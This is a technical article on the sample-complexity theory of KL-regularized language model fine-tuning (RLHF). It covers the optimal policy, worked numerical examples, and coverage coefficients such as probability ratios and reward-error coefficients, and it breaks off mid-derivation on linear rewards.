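# Coverage of the Reference Policy in the Theory of KL-Regularized Language Model Fine-Tuning

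## Fine-tuning as a one-step decision problem with a KL penalty

Developers first train a language model to predict how passages continue in a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers to instructions. In a further stage, they adjust it to score higher on some measure of quality, such as the judgement of human raters or a check that the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. When the measure comes from people, this stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human labels cost money, and theorists have studied, mostly since 2023, how many a developer needs. The number depends on the starting model, called the reference policy, and in particular on its coverage, meaning how well the responses it tends to produce represent the responses that matter.

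Developers also deliberately keep the new model close to the reference policy. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 on human choices between story continuations and between summaries. They subtracted from the reward a penalty that grew as the new model's outputs drifted from the reference policy's. They used the penalty to keep the outputs varied and to keep the model within the range of text where the learned reward could still be trusted. In the story tasks, where raters judged only style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic.

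### The model

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, model KL-regularized fine-tuning as a contextual bandit. In a contextual bandit, the learner (here, whoever runs the training) sees a situation, picks one action and receives a reward, and the episode ends. For a language model, the situation is a prompt $x$ drawn from a distribution $d$, and the action is a whole response $a$. A policy $\pi$ assigns each response a probability $\pi(a|x)$ given the prompt, so a language model is a policy. The reward $R(x,a)$ is a number between 0 and 1.

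The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is typically the checkpoint that comes out of supervised fine-tuning, as in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), and it is random: it can give different responses to the same prompt. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new policy has moved from it at a prompt:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)}.$$

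This is zero when the two policies agree and infinite when the new policy puts any probability on a response that the reference never produces. The learner wants to maximize the average reward minus this penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim d}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,R(x,a) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

The parameter $\eta$ is the *inverse* strength of the penalty, so a large $\eta$ means a weak penalty and a policy that can move far. This is easy to trip over, because the literature does not agree on the letter. Xiong and colleagues use $\eta$ for the penalty weight itself, which is $1/\eta$ here, and Ziegler and colleagues call that weight $\beta$. When Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, write of "large regularization", they mean small $\eta$. For a sense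 of scale, Ziegler and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ for news summaries and $0.03$ for summaries of Reddit posts, which is $\eta = 10$ and about $33$. (They rescaled their rewards to have variance 1 rather than confining them to $[0,1]$, so the comparison is loose.)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if we maximized the reward alone, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-reward response, or spread it over the few that tie. They argue that this collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. One can object that collapse is exactly what the user wants when a prompt has one right answer. Korbak and colleagues concede part of this, but note that a full distribution over answers still lets one measure the model's uncertainty and combine several samples into a better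 answer.

### The best policy under the penalty

The penalized objective has a closed-form solution, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Fix a prompt $x$ and define

$$Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\eta R(x,a)}\big], \qquad \pi^*(a|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)\,e^{\eta R(x,a)}}{Z(x)}.$$

Taking logarithms in the second formula and solving for the reward gives

$$R(x,a) = \tfrac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi^*(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)} + \tfrac{1}{\eta}\log Z(x).$$

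Now substitute this for $R$ in the objective. The terms in $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and for any policy $\pi$ with finite KL what remains at this prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}R(x,a) - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{\eta}\log Z(x) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same. So the regularized optimum $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy, and its value at the prompt is $\frac{1}{\eta}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\eta R}]$.

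The suboptimality of any other policy $\pi$ is how far its penalized value, averaged over prompts from $d$, falls short of the value of $\pi^*$. By the same line, it equals exactly $\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The goal in the theory is to find a policy whose suboptimality is at most some small $\varepsilon$.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and $e^{\eta R}$ as the evidence. A response with prior probability zero therefore has posterior probability zero, however high its reward and however large $\eta$. As $\eta$ approaches 0, $\pi^*$ approaches the reference policy. As $\eta$ grows, $\pi^*$ concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference policy can produce.

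### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has one right answer with reward 1, and every other answer has reward 0. The reference policy gives the right answer with probability 0.01. With $\eta = 5$, the right answer's weight becomes $0.01 \times e^5 \approx 1.48$, while the other answers keep their combined weight of 0.99. Hence $Z \approx 2.47$, and $\pi^*$ gives the right answer with probability $1.48/2.47 \approx 0.60$.

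| $\eta$ | Probability of the right answer under $\pi^*$ | KL divergence of $\pi^*$ from the reference | Penalized value of $\pi^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.01 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 0.181 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 4.56 | 0.540 |

The optimal policy changes abruptly with $\eta$. It is still wrong five times in six at $\eta = 3$, but nearly always right at $\eta = 10$.

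The theory evaluates policies by penalized value, which is not how a user would judge them. At $\eta = 5$, a policy that always gives the right answer has a reward of 1 but a penalty of $\frac{1}{5}\log 100 \approx 0.92$. Its value is 0.079, about 0.10 below that of $\pi^*$. The reference policy itself has a value of 0.01, about 0.17 below the optimum. Near the optimum, the penalized value is not very sensitive to changes in the policy. Lowering the right answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.45, and scaling the other answers up in proportion, reduces the value by only about 0.009. A bound of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ on the gap to the optimum therefore allows a policy that is right 45% of the time when the optimal policy is right 60% of the time.

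### What the learner knows about the reward

If the learner knew $R$, the problem would be purely computational. Instead, the learner has a reward class, which is a set of candidate reward functions, and uses labels to choose among them. The usual procedure is to fit an estimate $\hat R$ to the labels and substitute it for $R$ in the closed form, which gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\eta \hat R}$.

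Nearly all the results assume realizability, meaning that the true reward function is one of the candidates. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) states this as its first assumption. The assumption is strong when the reward represents human judgements, because nobody can check that some setting of a neural network's parameters reproduces those judgements on every prompt and response.

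The bounds depend on the size of the class through $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of candidates if the class is finite and the covering number if it is infinite. The covering number is the smallest number of functions such that every candidate lies within a fixed small distance of one of them at every prompt and response. The logarithm appears because the chance that a given wrong candidate fits the data well falls exponentially with the number of informative labels, so doubling the number of candidates adds only a constant to the labels needed. If the reference policy in the worked example spreads its probability evenly over 100 answers, and the learner knows that exactly one is right, then there are 100 candidates and $\log N \approx 4.6$.

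For reward functions that are linear in $k$ features of the prompt and response, $\log N$ grows in proportion to $k$, up to a logarithmic factor. A table, by contrast, has a separate reward for every prompt-response pair, so the label on one pair carries no information about any other. Ji and colleagues study this case and take $\log N$ to grow roughly in proportion to the number of prompts times the number of responses. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, so a table is impractical for language. Any useful bound has to rely on a class of reward functions in which prompts and responses share structure.

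Sample complexity is the number of labelled responses the learner needs to reach suboptimality $\varepsilon$ with high probability, say 95%. It is a worst-case figure because the guarantee has to hold whichever candidate in the class is the true reward.

### Ratings and comparisons

A rating label equals $R(x,a)$ plus random noise that averages to zero. Examples include a rater's score from 1 to 5, after rescaling, and an automatic right-or-wrong check on a mathematics answer.

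With preference labels the rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Ziegler and colleagues chose comparisons (among four options, in their case) because they had found that people could not give consistent fine-grained numbers. The standard assumption here is the Bradley–Terry model, in which

$$\Pr(a_1 \text{ beats } a_2) = \frac{e^{R(x,a_1)}}{e^{R(x,a_1)}+e^{R(x,a_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,a_1)-R(x,a_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

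The learner then picks the candidate reward that makes the observed choices most likely. Comparisons give information only about differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, but that is all the learner needs. Adding a constant to every reward at a prompt multiplies the numerator of $\pi^*$ and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, so $\pi^*$ does not change.

The scale of the reward matters. In the worked example, the right answer beats a wrong one with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, the most lopsided preference possible with rewards in $[0,1]$. Two raters who judge independently would then agree at most about 61% of the time ($0.73^2 + 0.27^2$). Korbak and colleagues quote agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% from two well-known RLHF projects. The Bradley–Terry model can match those rates only if rewards span a range wider than 1, and a wider range weakens the theoretical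 bounds. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) has a factor of $e^B$ in its bound for preference labels, where $B$ is the top of the reward range, but only $B^2$ for rating labels.

### Where the responses come from

In the offline setting, the learner has only a fixed dataset. Zhao, Ji and colleagues assume that its prompts come from $d$ and its responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference policy then both anchors the penalty and determines which responses carry labels. In the worked example, 100 labelled responses to the prompt would miss the right answer about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$), although $\pi^*$ should give that answer more than half the time. Coverage coefficients measure this mismatch between $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi^*$.

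In the online setting, the learner can generate responses from an updated policy and have them labelled. Ziegler and colleagues trained models both online and offline. On the story task that rewarded positive sentiment, raters split evenly between the two models, each trained with 5,000 labels. Raters preferred the online model's summaries of Reddit posts, and the offline model's summaries were often inaccurate.

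### What the model leaves out

A bandit episode ends after one response, so the bandit setting does not cover conversations in which the first answer changes what the user asks next, or tasks in which the model uses a tool, reads the result and continues. Zhao, Ye and colleagues expect their techniques to extend to multi-step problems, but leave that to future work.

Most of these papers also assume an oracle that, given a reward function, returns the exact policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\eta \hat R}$, so the label counts in this theory are what a learner with unlimited computation would need. Real training only approximates that policy. In a test with a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal reward and found that training still fell significantly short of it after two million samples, the number used in their main experiments. Longer training largely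 closed the gap. They also found that runs with the same penalty weight but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences.

The bandit formulation defines the true reward as the average of the labels, so it accounts for noise that averages to zero but treats a systematic error as part of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues ran into this problem with summarization. They told raters to penalize inaccuracy but did not tell them to penalize copying, and the language model trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles, so the model was doing well by the bandit's measure of reward.

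## Coverage as a ratio of probabilities

The simplest measure of coverage is the probability that a policy gives a response divided by the probability that the reference policy gives it. In the worked example at $\eta = 5$, the regularized optimum gives the right answer 60% of the time and the reference policy gives it 1% of the time, so the ratio is 60.

The ratio limits how much a learner's mistakes can grow between the data and the new policy. Write $\Delta(x,a)$ for the error in the estimated reward, and suppose that $\pi(a|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)$ is at most $C$ at every prompt and response. Then

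$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d,\,a\sim\pi}\,\Delta^2 \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim d,\,a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\tfrac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)}\,\Delta^2\Big] \;\le\; C\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d,\,a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\Delta^2 .$$

The average on the right is typically inversely proportional to the number of labels on the reference policy's responses. A learner facing a ratio of $C$ may therefore need $C$ times as many labels to be equally accurate under $\pi$. It remains open which policies the bound $C$ has to hold for, and the choice changes $C$ by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

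### Origins in multi-step problems

Theorists first used such ratios, which they call concentrability coefficients, in multi-step reinforcement learning, where a learner's actions affect which situations it meets next. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, credit the original definition to a 2003 paper by Munos and use a simplified version. They assume that no distribution over situations and actions that a policy could produce after some number of steps exceeds $C$ times the data distribution for any situation and action. The number of samples in their guarantees is proportional to $C$.

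In multi-step problems, however, Chen and Jiang conjectured that a bounded $C$ and realizability are not enough to make learning from a fixed dataset feasible, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) confirmed that the learner needs either stricter coverage or a stronger assumption about its function class. The bandit model of fine-tuning does not have this problem. A multi-step learner must estimate an action's long-run value from data that record only the next step, whereas each rating in the bandit is a noisy measurement of the quantity the learner wants to estimate. Realizability is enough for that kind of supervised learning.

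The bandit also simplifies the ratio itself. The policy has no influence on which prompts arrive, so if the training prompts come from $d$, the ratio of joint probabilities is

$$\frac{d(x)\,\pi(a|x)}{d(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)} = \frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)} .$$

The prompt distribution cancels, which leaves a ratio that is conditional on the prompt.

### The ratio over all policies

The most demanding coefficient allows any policy at all:

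$$C_{\text{all}} = \max_{\pi,\,x,\,a}\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)} = \frac{1}{\min_{x,a}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)} .$$

The second equality holds because some policy assigns probability 1 to the response that the reference policy is least likely to give. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "global coverage" for a finite bound on this quantity.

$C_{\text{all}}$ is enormous for language models, which write in tokens (words or pieces of words). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{940}$ possible responses of 200 tokens. Their probabilities sum to at most 1, so the least likely response has a probability of at most about $10^{-940}$, and $C_{\text{all}}$ is at least about $10^{940}$, however good the reference policy is. If the developer generates data with a sampling rule that never picks very unlikely tokens, some responses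 have probability zero and $C_{\text{all}}$ is infinite.

The coefficient can be large even when the problem is easy. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives the example of a bandit with two actions, where the data contain many samples of the good action and very few of the bad one. If the bad action appears once in a million samples, $C_{\text{all}}$ is a million, although finding a good policy is trivial. Such coverage is still useful because a learner that doesn't guard against errors in its reward estimates can end up with any policy. If its estimate is far too high for a response that isn't in its data, it will move towards that response, and only a bound over all policies limits the harm.

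### The ratio near the reference policy

KL-regularized training does not end up just anywhere, and Song and colleagues use this to weaken the requirement. Their local coverage condition considers only policies whose KL divergence from the reference, averaged over prompts, is at most some budget $\kappa$:

$$C_{\kappa} = \max\Big\{\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)} \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim d}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\kappa\Big\},$$

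where the maximum runs over policies, responses, and prompts that have positive probability under $d$. These policies are a subset of all policies, so $C_\kappa \le C_{\text{all}}$. A policy that puts weight on a response the reference never gives has infinite KL divergence, so $C_\kappa$ stays finite where $C_{\text{all}}$ may not. Song and colleagues show that this weaker condition is enough for one family of training methods and not for another.

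Song and colleagues note that $C_\kappa$ can still be very large, because the ratio at a response can reach about $\exp(\kappa/\pi(a|x))$, and they add the assumption that $C_\kappa$ is reasonably small. For example, suppose the reference policy picks each token of a 200-token response with probability 0.1, so that the whole response has probability $10^{-200}$. Suppose also that the new policy gives this response with probability $1/230$ and otherwise samples from the reference policy. Because KL divergence is convex, the new policy's divergence from the reference policy is at most $\frac{1}{230}\log 10^{200} \approx 2$, which is about the divergence of $\pi^*$ in the worked example at $\eta=5$. The ratio at the chosen response is more than $10^{197}$, only about 230 times smaller than the $10^{200}$ possible with no KL budget.

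Averaging over prompts weakens the condition further. If a prompt accounts for one in 230 draws from $d$, a policy can always give the $10^{-200}$ response to that prompt, match the reference policy on all others, and still have an average divergence of about 2. The ratio for that response is then $10^{200}$.

Some theorists reverse the two policies in the penalty, using the forward KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) defines a local ratio for each direction and notes that neither can exceed $C_{\text{all}}$. The forward divergence penalizes the new policy for abandoning responses that the reference gives, but not for adding others, so a bound on it hardly limits the ratio. A policy that gives the $10^{-200}$ response 10% of the time, and otherwise copies the reference, has a forward divergence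 of at most $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.11$ and a ratio of about $10^{199}$.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over the new policy's responses, so a rare response with a very large ratio barely affects it. But if a learner follows the closed form and its reward estimate stays in $[0,1]$, the ratio cannot exceed $e^\eta$ at any response, by the same derivation as for the optimal policy.

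### The ratio for the optimal policy alone

The least demanding coefficient considers only the policy the learner is aiming for:

$$C^* = \max_{x,a}\frac{\pi^*(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)} .$$

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, built a theory of learning from fixed datasets around this quantity, for problems without a KL penalty. They wanted one framework for expert demonstrations and data that sample every action, which researchers had treated separately. If the data come from the optimal policy, $C^* = 1$. If every action has probability at least $\mu$ in every situation, $C^*$ is at most $1/\mu$. The coefficient is never below 1, because one probability distribution cannot be smaller than another everywhere.

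The definition carries over to the KL-regularized problem with $\pi^*$ now standing for the regularized optimum, and this changes its behaviour. Substituting the closed form gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)} = \frac{e^{\eta R(x,a)}}{Z(x)}.$$

With rewards in $[0,1]$, the numerator is at most $e^\eta$. The denominator is the average of $e^{\eta R}$ over the reference policy's responses, which is at least 1 because every value of $e^{\eta R}$ is at least 1. Therefore $C^* \le e^\eta$ for any reference policy and reward function. Zhao, Ji and colleagues and Ji and colleagues both note this bound because it limits how large $C^*$ can be in their hard examples. If rewards span a range of width $B$, the same argument gives a bound of $e^{\eta B}$.

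There is also a cap that does not depend on $\eta$. Let $R_{\max}(x)$ be the highest reward among the responses the reference policy can give to prompt $x$, and let $m(x)$ be the total probability it puts on responses with that reward. These responses alone contribute $m(x)\,e^{\eta R_{\max}(x)}$ to $Z(x)$, so the ratio is at most $1/m(x)$. To see when the ratio gets there, divide the numerator and the denominator by $e^{\eta R_{\max}(x)}$. The largest ratio at the prompt is then

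$$\frac{1}{\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)\,e^{-\eta\,(R_{\max}(x)-R(x,a))}} .$$

As $\eta$ grows, the terms for responses with less than the best reward vanish. The sum then tends to $m(x)$, the reference policy's mass on the best responses, and the ratio at each prompt rises to $1/m(x)$. At a finite $\eta$, responses with slightly lower rewards also contribute. With $\eta = 10$, for example, a response whose reward is 0.01 below the best keeps about 90% of its weight in the sum. In practice, the relevant mass is that of responses whose reward is within roughly $1/\eta$ of the best.

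The table applies this to the worked example. Each cell gives $C^*$, followed in brackets by the probability of the right answer under $\pi^*$.

| Reference probability of the right answer | $\eta = 5$ | $\eta = 10$ | $\eta = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60 (0.60) | 99.6 (0.996) | 100 (1.00) |
| 0.0001 | 146 (0.015) | 6,878 (0.69) | 10,000 (1.00) |
| 0.000001 | 148 (0.00015) | 21,552 (0.022) | 998,000 (0.998) |
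| The cap $e^\eta$ | 148 | 22,026 | 485 million |

At $\eta = 5$, making the right answer 10,000 times rarer only raises $C^*$ from 60 to 148, because the KL cap binds. The data still cover the rare answer much less well than the common one. A dataset of 10,000 labels would contain about 100 copies of the common answer and, 99 times out of 100, no copy of the rare one. $C^*$ stays moderate because the regularized optimum gives the rare answer only about once in 7,000 attempts. When the right answer is this rare, the reference policy is within 0.00003 of the optimal penalized value, so a learner who wants $\varepsilon = 0.01$ needs no labels.

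A small $C^*$ can therefore mean either that the reference policy already puts much of its mass on the best responses or that the penalty is so strong that $\pi^*$ stays close to the reference policy. In the unpenalized setting of Rashidinejad and colleagues, only the first is possible. For a bandit with a single situation, $C^* < 2$ then means that the optimal action makes up more than half of the data, so a learner can ignore the rewards, choose the most common action, and be wrong with a probability that falls exponentially in the number of samples. With a KL penalty, a small $C^*$ no longer implies that the best response is common. At $\eta = 0.5$, $C^*$ is at most 1.65 even if the reference policy gives the best response a probability of one in a million.

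When $\eta$ is large, the cap $e^\eta$ is uninformative. At $\eta = 33$, roughly the setting Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries of Reddit posts, it exceeds $10^{14}$. The important quantity is then $1/m(x)$, which is small if the starting model produces good responses at a reasonable rate.

The formula also matters when developers penalize distance from several reference models at once. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* shows that a weighted sum of KL penalties acts like a single penalty towards a blend of the models, which is their weighted geometric mean rescaled to sum to 1. Small values pull a geometric mean down sharply. If one model gives the right answer with probability 0.01 and another with probability 0.000001, an equally weighted blend gives it with probability of about 0.0001, supposing the two models distribute their wrong answers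 alike. At $\eta = 10$, when the labelled responses also come from the blend, $C^*$ is 6,878, compared with 99.6 for the better model alone. A response that either model never gives has probability zero in the blend.

### Many good responses

Most requests have more than one good answer, and $C^*$ can be small even when each of them is unlikely under the reference policy. Suppose an answer has a million acceptable phrasings with equal reward, each with reference probability $10^{-7}$. Their total probability is 0.1, so a policy that chooses uniformly among them has a ratio of 10, and $C^*$ is at most 10. A policy that always gives one particular phrasing has a ratio of ten million.

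Ji and colleagues study the general case, in which the reference policy is uniform over $A$ responses, of which $K$ are suboptimal and the rest tie for best. As $\eta$ grows, $\pi^*$ tends to the reference policy restricted to the best responses, and $C^*$ tends to $A/(A-K)$. For a deterministic policy that gives one of the best responses, the ratio is $A$. Without a penalty, both policies are optimal and the theorist has to choose which one to measure against. With the KL penalty, the optimal policy in this limit is the restricted reference policy, which has the smallest maximum ratio of any policy that gives only best responses. Any such policy puts a total probability of 1 on a set to which the reference assigns $m(x)$, so its ratio must be at least $1/m(x)$ for some response, and the restricted reference policy attains exactly that bound.

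One drawback is that $C^*$ does not reflect how thinly the labels are spread. In another construction by Ji and colleagues, $A$ equally good responses share a reference mass of $1/C$, and a single slightly worse response takes the rest. They set the rewards so that $\pi^*$ puts half its probability on the good responses as a group and half on the worse one, so $C^* = C/2$ for any $A$. With $C = 4$ and $A = 10{,}000$, $C^*$ is only 2, yet each good response receives one label in 40,000. A learner who treats the responses as unrelated needs a very large dataset to estimate all those rewards, while one who knows that the good responses are equivalent needs very little data. A ratio of probabilities cannot distinguish these two learners because it does not involve the reward class, so theorists also use the reward-error coefficient $D^2$.

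### One badly covered prompt

Because $C^*$ is a maximum over prompts, a single prompt can determine it. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely prompts and $\eta = 10$. On all but one of them, the reference policy gives the right answer half the time, so the ratio is 2. On the remaining prompt, it gives the right answer with probability 0.0001, so the ratio, and therefore $C^*$, is 6,878. Yet a learner could keep the reference policy on that prompt and lose less than 0.0001 in average value. A bound proportional to $C^*$ then overstates the number of labels needed by a factor of thousands.

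An average is less brittle. *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaces the maximum with the average of the squared ratio over the data distribution, which equals the average ratio over the new policy's own responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d,\,a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\tfrac{\pi^*(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)}\Big)^2\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim d,\,a\sim\pi^*}\Big[\tfrac{\pi^*(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)}\Big] \le C^* .$$

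In the example this average is about 2.5. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average absolute error under $\pi^*$ is at most the square root of the product of this average and the average squared error on the data. The average *squared* error under $\pi^*$ has no such bound. If the reward estimate is wrong only on the right answer to the bad prompt, the average squared error is 6,878 times larger under $\pi^*$ than on the data. Proofs that work with squared error therefore cannot simply replace the maximum with the average.

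### Prompts the ratio cannot see

Since $d(x)$ cancels from the ratio, $C_{\text{all}}$ and $C^*$ do not depend on how many labels a given prompt receives. ($C_\kappa$ and the averaged squared ratio do depend on $d$, because both involve an average over prompts.) The results of Rashidinejad and colleagues show what $C^*$ misses. For a contextual bandit with $S$ situations (at least two) and $N$ samples, and no structure connecting the situations, the best achievable suboptimality is, up to logarithmic factors,

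$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,(C^*-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N} .$$

With perfect expert data, $C^* = 1$ and the square-root term is zero, but the $S/N$ term remains. For example, with 10,000 prompts and 5,000 labels, at least half the prompts have no expert answer for the learner to copy.

The definitions also differ on prompts that $d$ never produces. Song and colleagues take the maximum only over prompts with positive probability, while Zhao, Ji and colleagues take it over every prompt. The cap $e^\eta$ holds under either definition because the ratio depends only on how the reference policy would answer and on the true reward. The cap therefore applies even to a prompt in a language absent from the training set, for which no one has labelled an answer.

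## Coverage as transfer of reward error

Probability ratios don't depend on the reward class, so they don't reflect what a label on one response implies about the rewards of others. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can make a problem look harder than it is. The optimal policy may often give a response that the reference policy seldom gives, which makes $C^*$ very large. But if every candidate reward function scores that response about the same as one the reference policy gives often, labels on the common response are enough to estimate both rewards.

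### The definition

The reward-error coefficient at a prompt $x$ and response $a$ is

$$D^2(x,a) = \sup_{g,h}\; \frac{\big(g(x,a)-h(x,a)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim d,\,a'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\big(g(x',a')-h(x',a')\big)^2\big]},$$

where $g$ and $h$ range over the reward class. The numerator is the squared disagreement between two candidates at this one response, and the denominator is their average squared disagreement over the training distribution. The coefficient answers a question: if two candidate rewards agree on the training data, must they agree here too? If $D^2(x,a) = 4$, two candidates that typically differ by 0.01 on the data can differ by at most 0.02 here. If two candidates agree everywhere on the data and differ here, the coefficient is infinite, and no number of labels will settle which is right.

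Zhao, Ye and colleagues take the largest value over prompts and responses. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) average over the responses of the optimal policy instead:

$$D^2 = \max_{x,a} D^2(x,a), \qquad D^{*2} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim d,\,a\sim\pi^*}\,D^2(x,a).$$

An average cannot exceed a maximum, so $D^{*2} \le D^2$. The difference can be infinite, because a response that the reference policy never gives may have an infinite coefficient, which makes $D^2$ infinite. That response does not affect $D^{*2}$, because $\pi^*$ never gives it either.

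Realizability connects the definition to learning. The true reward $R$ is one of the candidates, and so is a least-squares estimate $\hat R$ chosen from the class, so the two are a pair to which the definition applies:

$$\big(\hat R(x,a)-R(x,a)\big)^2 \;\le\; D^2(x,a)\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim d,\,a'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat R-R)^2\big].$$

Zhao, Ji and colleagues show that, with high probability, the average on the right is at most a constant times $\log N/n$ for $n$ ratings. The error at any single response is then at most of order $\sqrt{D^2(x,a)\log N/n}$. A probability ratio alone does not bound the error at individual responses, because it only converts one average into another.

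The coefficient differs between the two learners in the construction by Ji and colleagues, where each of 10,000 equally good responses has reference probability $1/40{,}000$. For a learner who treats the responses as unrelated, $D^2(x,a) = 40{,}000$ at each of them and $D^{*2}$ is about 20,000. A learner who knows they are equivalent can treat them as a single response with probability $1/4$, so $D^2(x,a) = 4$ and $D^{*2}$ is about 2.7.

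Zhao, Ye and colleagues adapted the idea from work on multi-step problems and from the eluder dimension, a related quantity for learners that gather labels as they go. *Pessimistic Nonlinear Least-Squares Value Iteration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a similar divergence on the recorded dataset. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) already averages over the optimal policy, and it adds a positive constant $\lambda$ to the total squared disagreement on the data, so the coefficient is at most $n/\lambda$ when rewards are in $[0,1]$. Without $\lambda$, the coefficient has no such bound and can be huge because of two candidates whose disagreement on the data is far too small for $n$ noisy labels to detect.

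### Rewards with no shared structure

In a table, two candidates can differ at one prompt-response pair and agree everywhere else. If they differ by $u$ there, the numerator is $u^2$ and the denominator is $d(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)\,u^2$, so

$$D^2(x,a) = \frac{1}{d(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)} .$$

This coefficient is the reciprocal of the probability that a random label falls on the pair. If a prompt makes up one in 10,000 draws and an answer to it has reference probability 0.01, the pair's coefficient is one million. The probability ratios don't include the factor of 10,000 because $d(x)$ cancels from them.

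No reward class has a larger coefficient than the table. For any $g$ and $h$, the denominator includes their squared disagreement at $(x,a)$ weighted by $d(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)$, so the ratio is at most the reciprocal of that weight. If a class of neural networks is flexible enough to change the output at one response without changing it anywhere else in the data's support, its coefficient there equals the table's. Shrinking the class lowers $D^2$ but makes the class less likely to contain the true reward.

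Averaging the table's coefficient over $\pi^*$ gives

$$D^{*2} = \sum_x d(x)\sum_a \frac{\pi^*(a|x)}{d(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)} = \sum_{x}\sum_a\frac{\pi^*(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)} .$$

The prompt distribution cancels again, but this time a sum over prompts remains. A rare prompt adds as much as a common one because its large coefficient offsets its small weight. $C^*$ is the largest term in this sum, so with $S$ prompts and $A$ responses, $D^{*2} \le S A\,C^*$. If the optimal policy is the reference policy, every ratio is 1, so $C^* = 1$ and $D^{*2} = SA$, the number of separate rewards the learner has to estimate.

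### Linear rewards

Suppose that the reward is linear in $k$ features, $R(x,a) = \theta\cdot\phi(x,a)$, where $\phi(x,a)$ is the vector of features and the learner has to find the weights $\theta$. Two candidates whose weights differ by $v$ disagree by $v\cdot\phi(x,a)$. Write $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim d,\,a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\phi\phi^\top]$ for the feature covariance of the training data (uncentred, so it includes the features' means). The average squared disagreement is then $v^\top\Sigma v$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

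$$\frac{(v\cdot\phi)^2}{v^\top\Sigma v} \;\le\; \phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi ,$$

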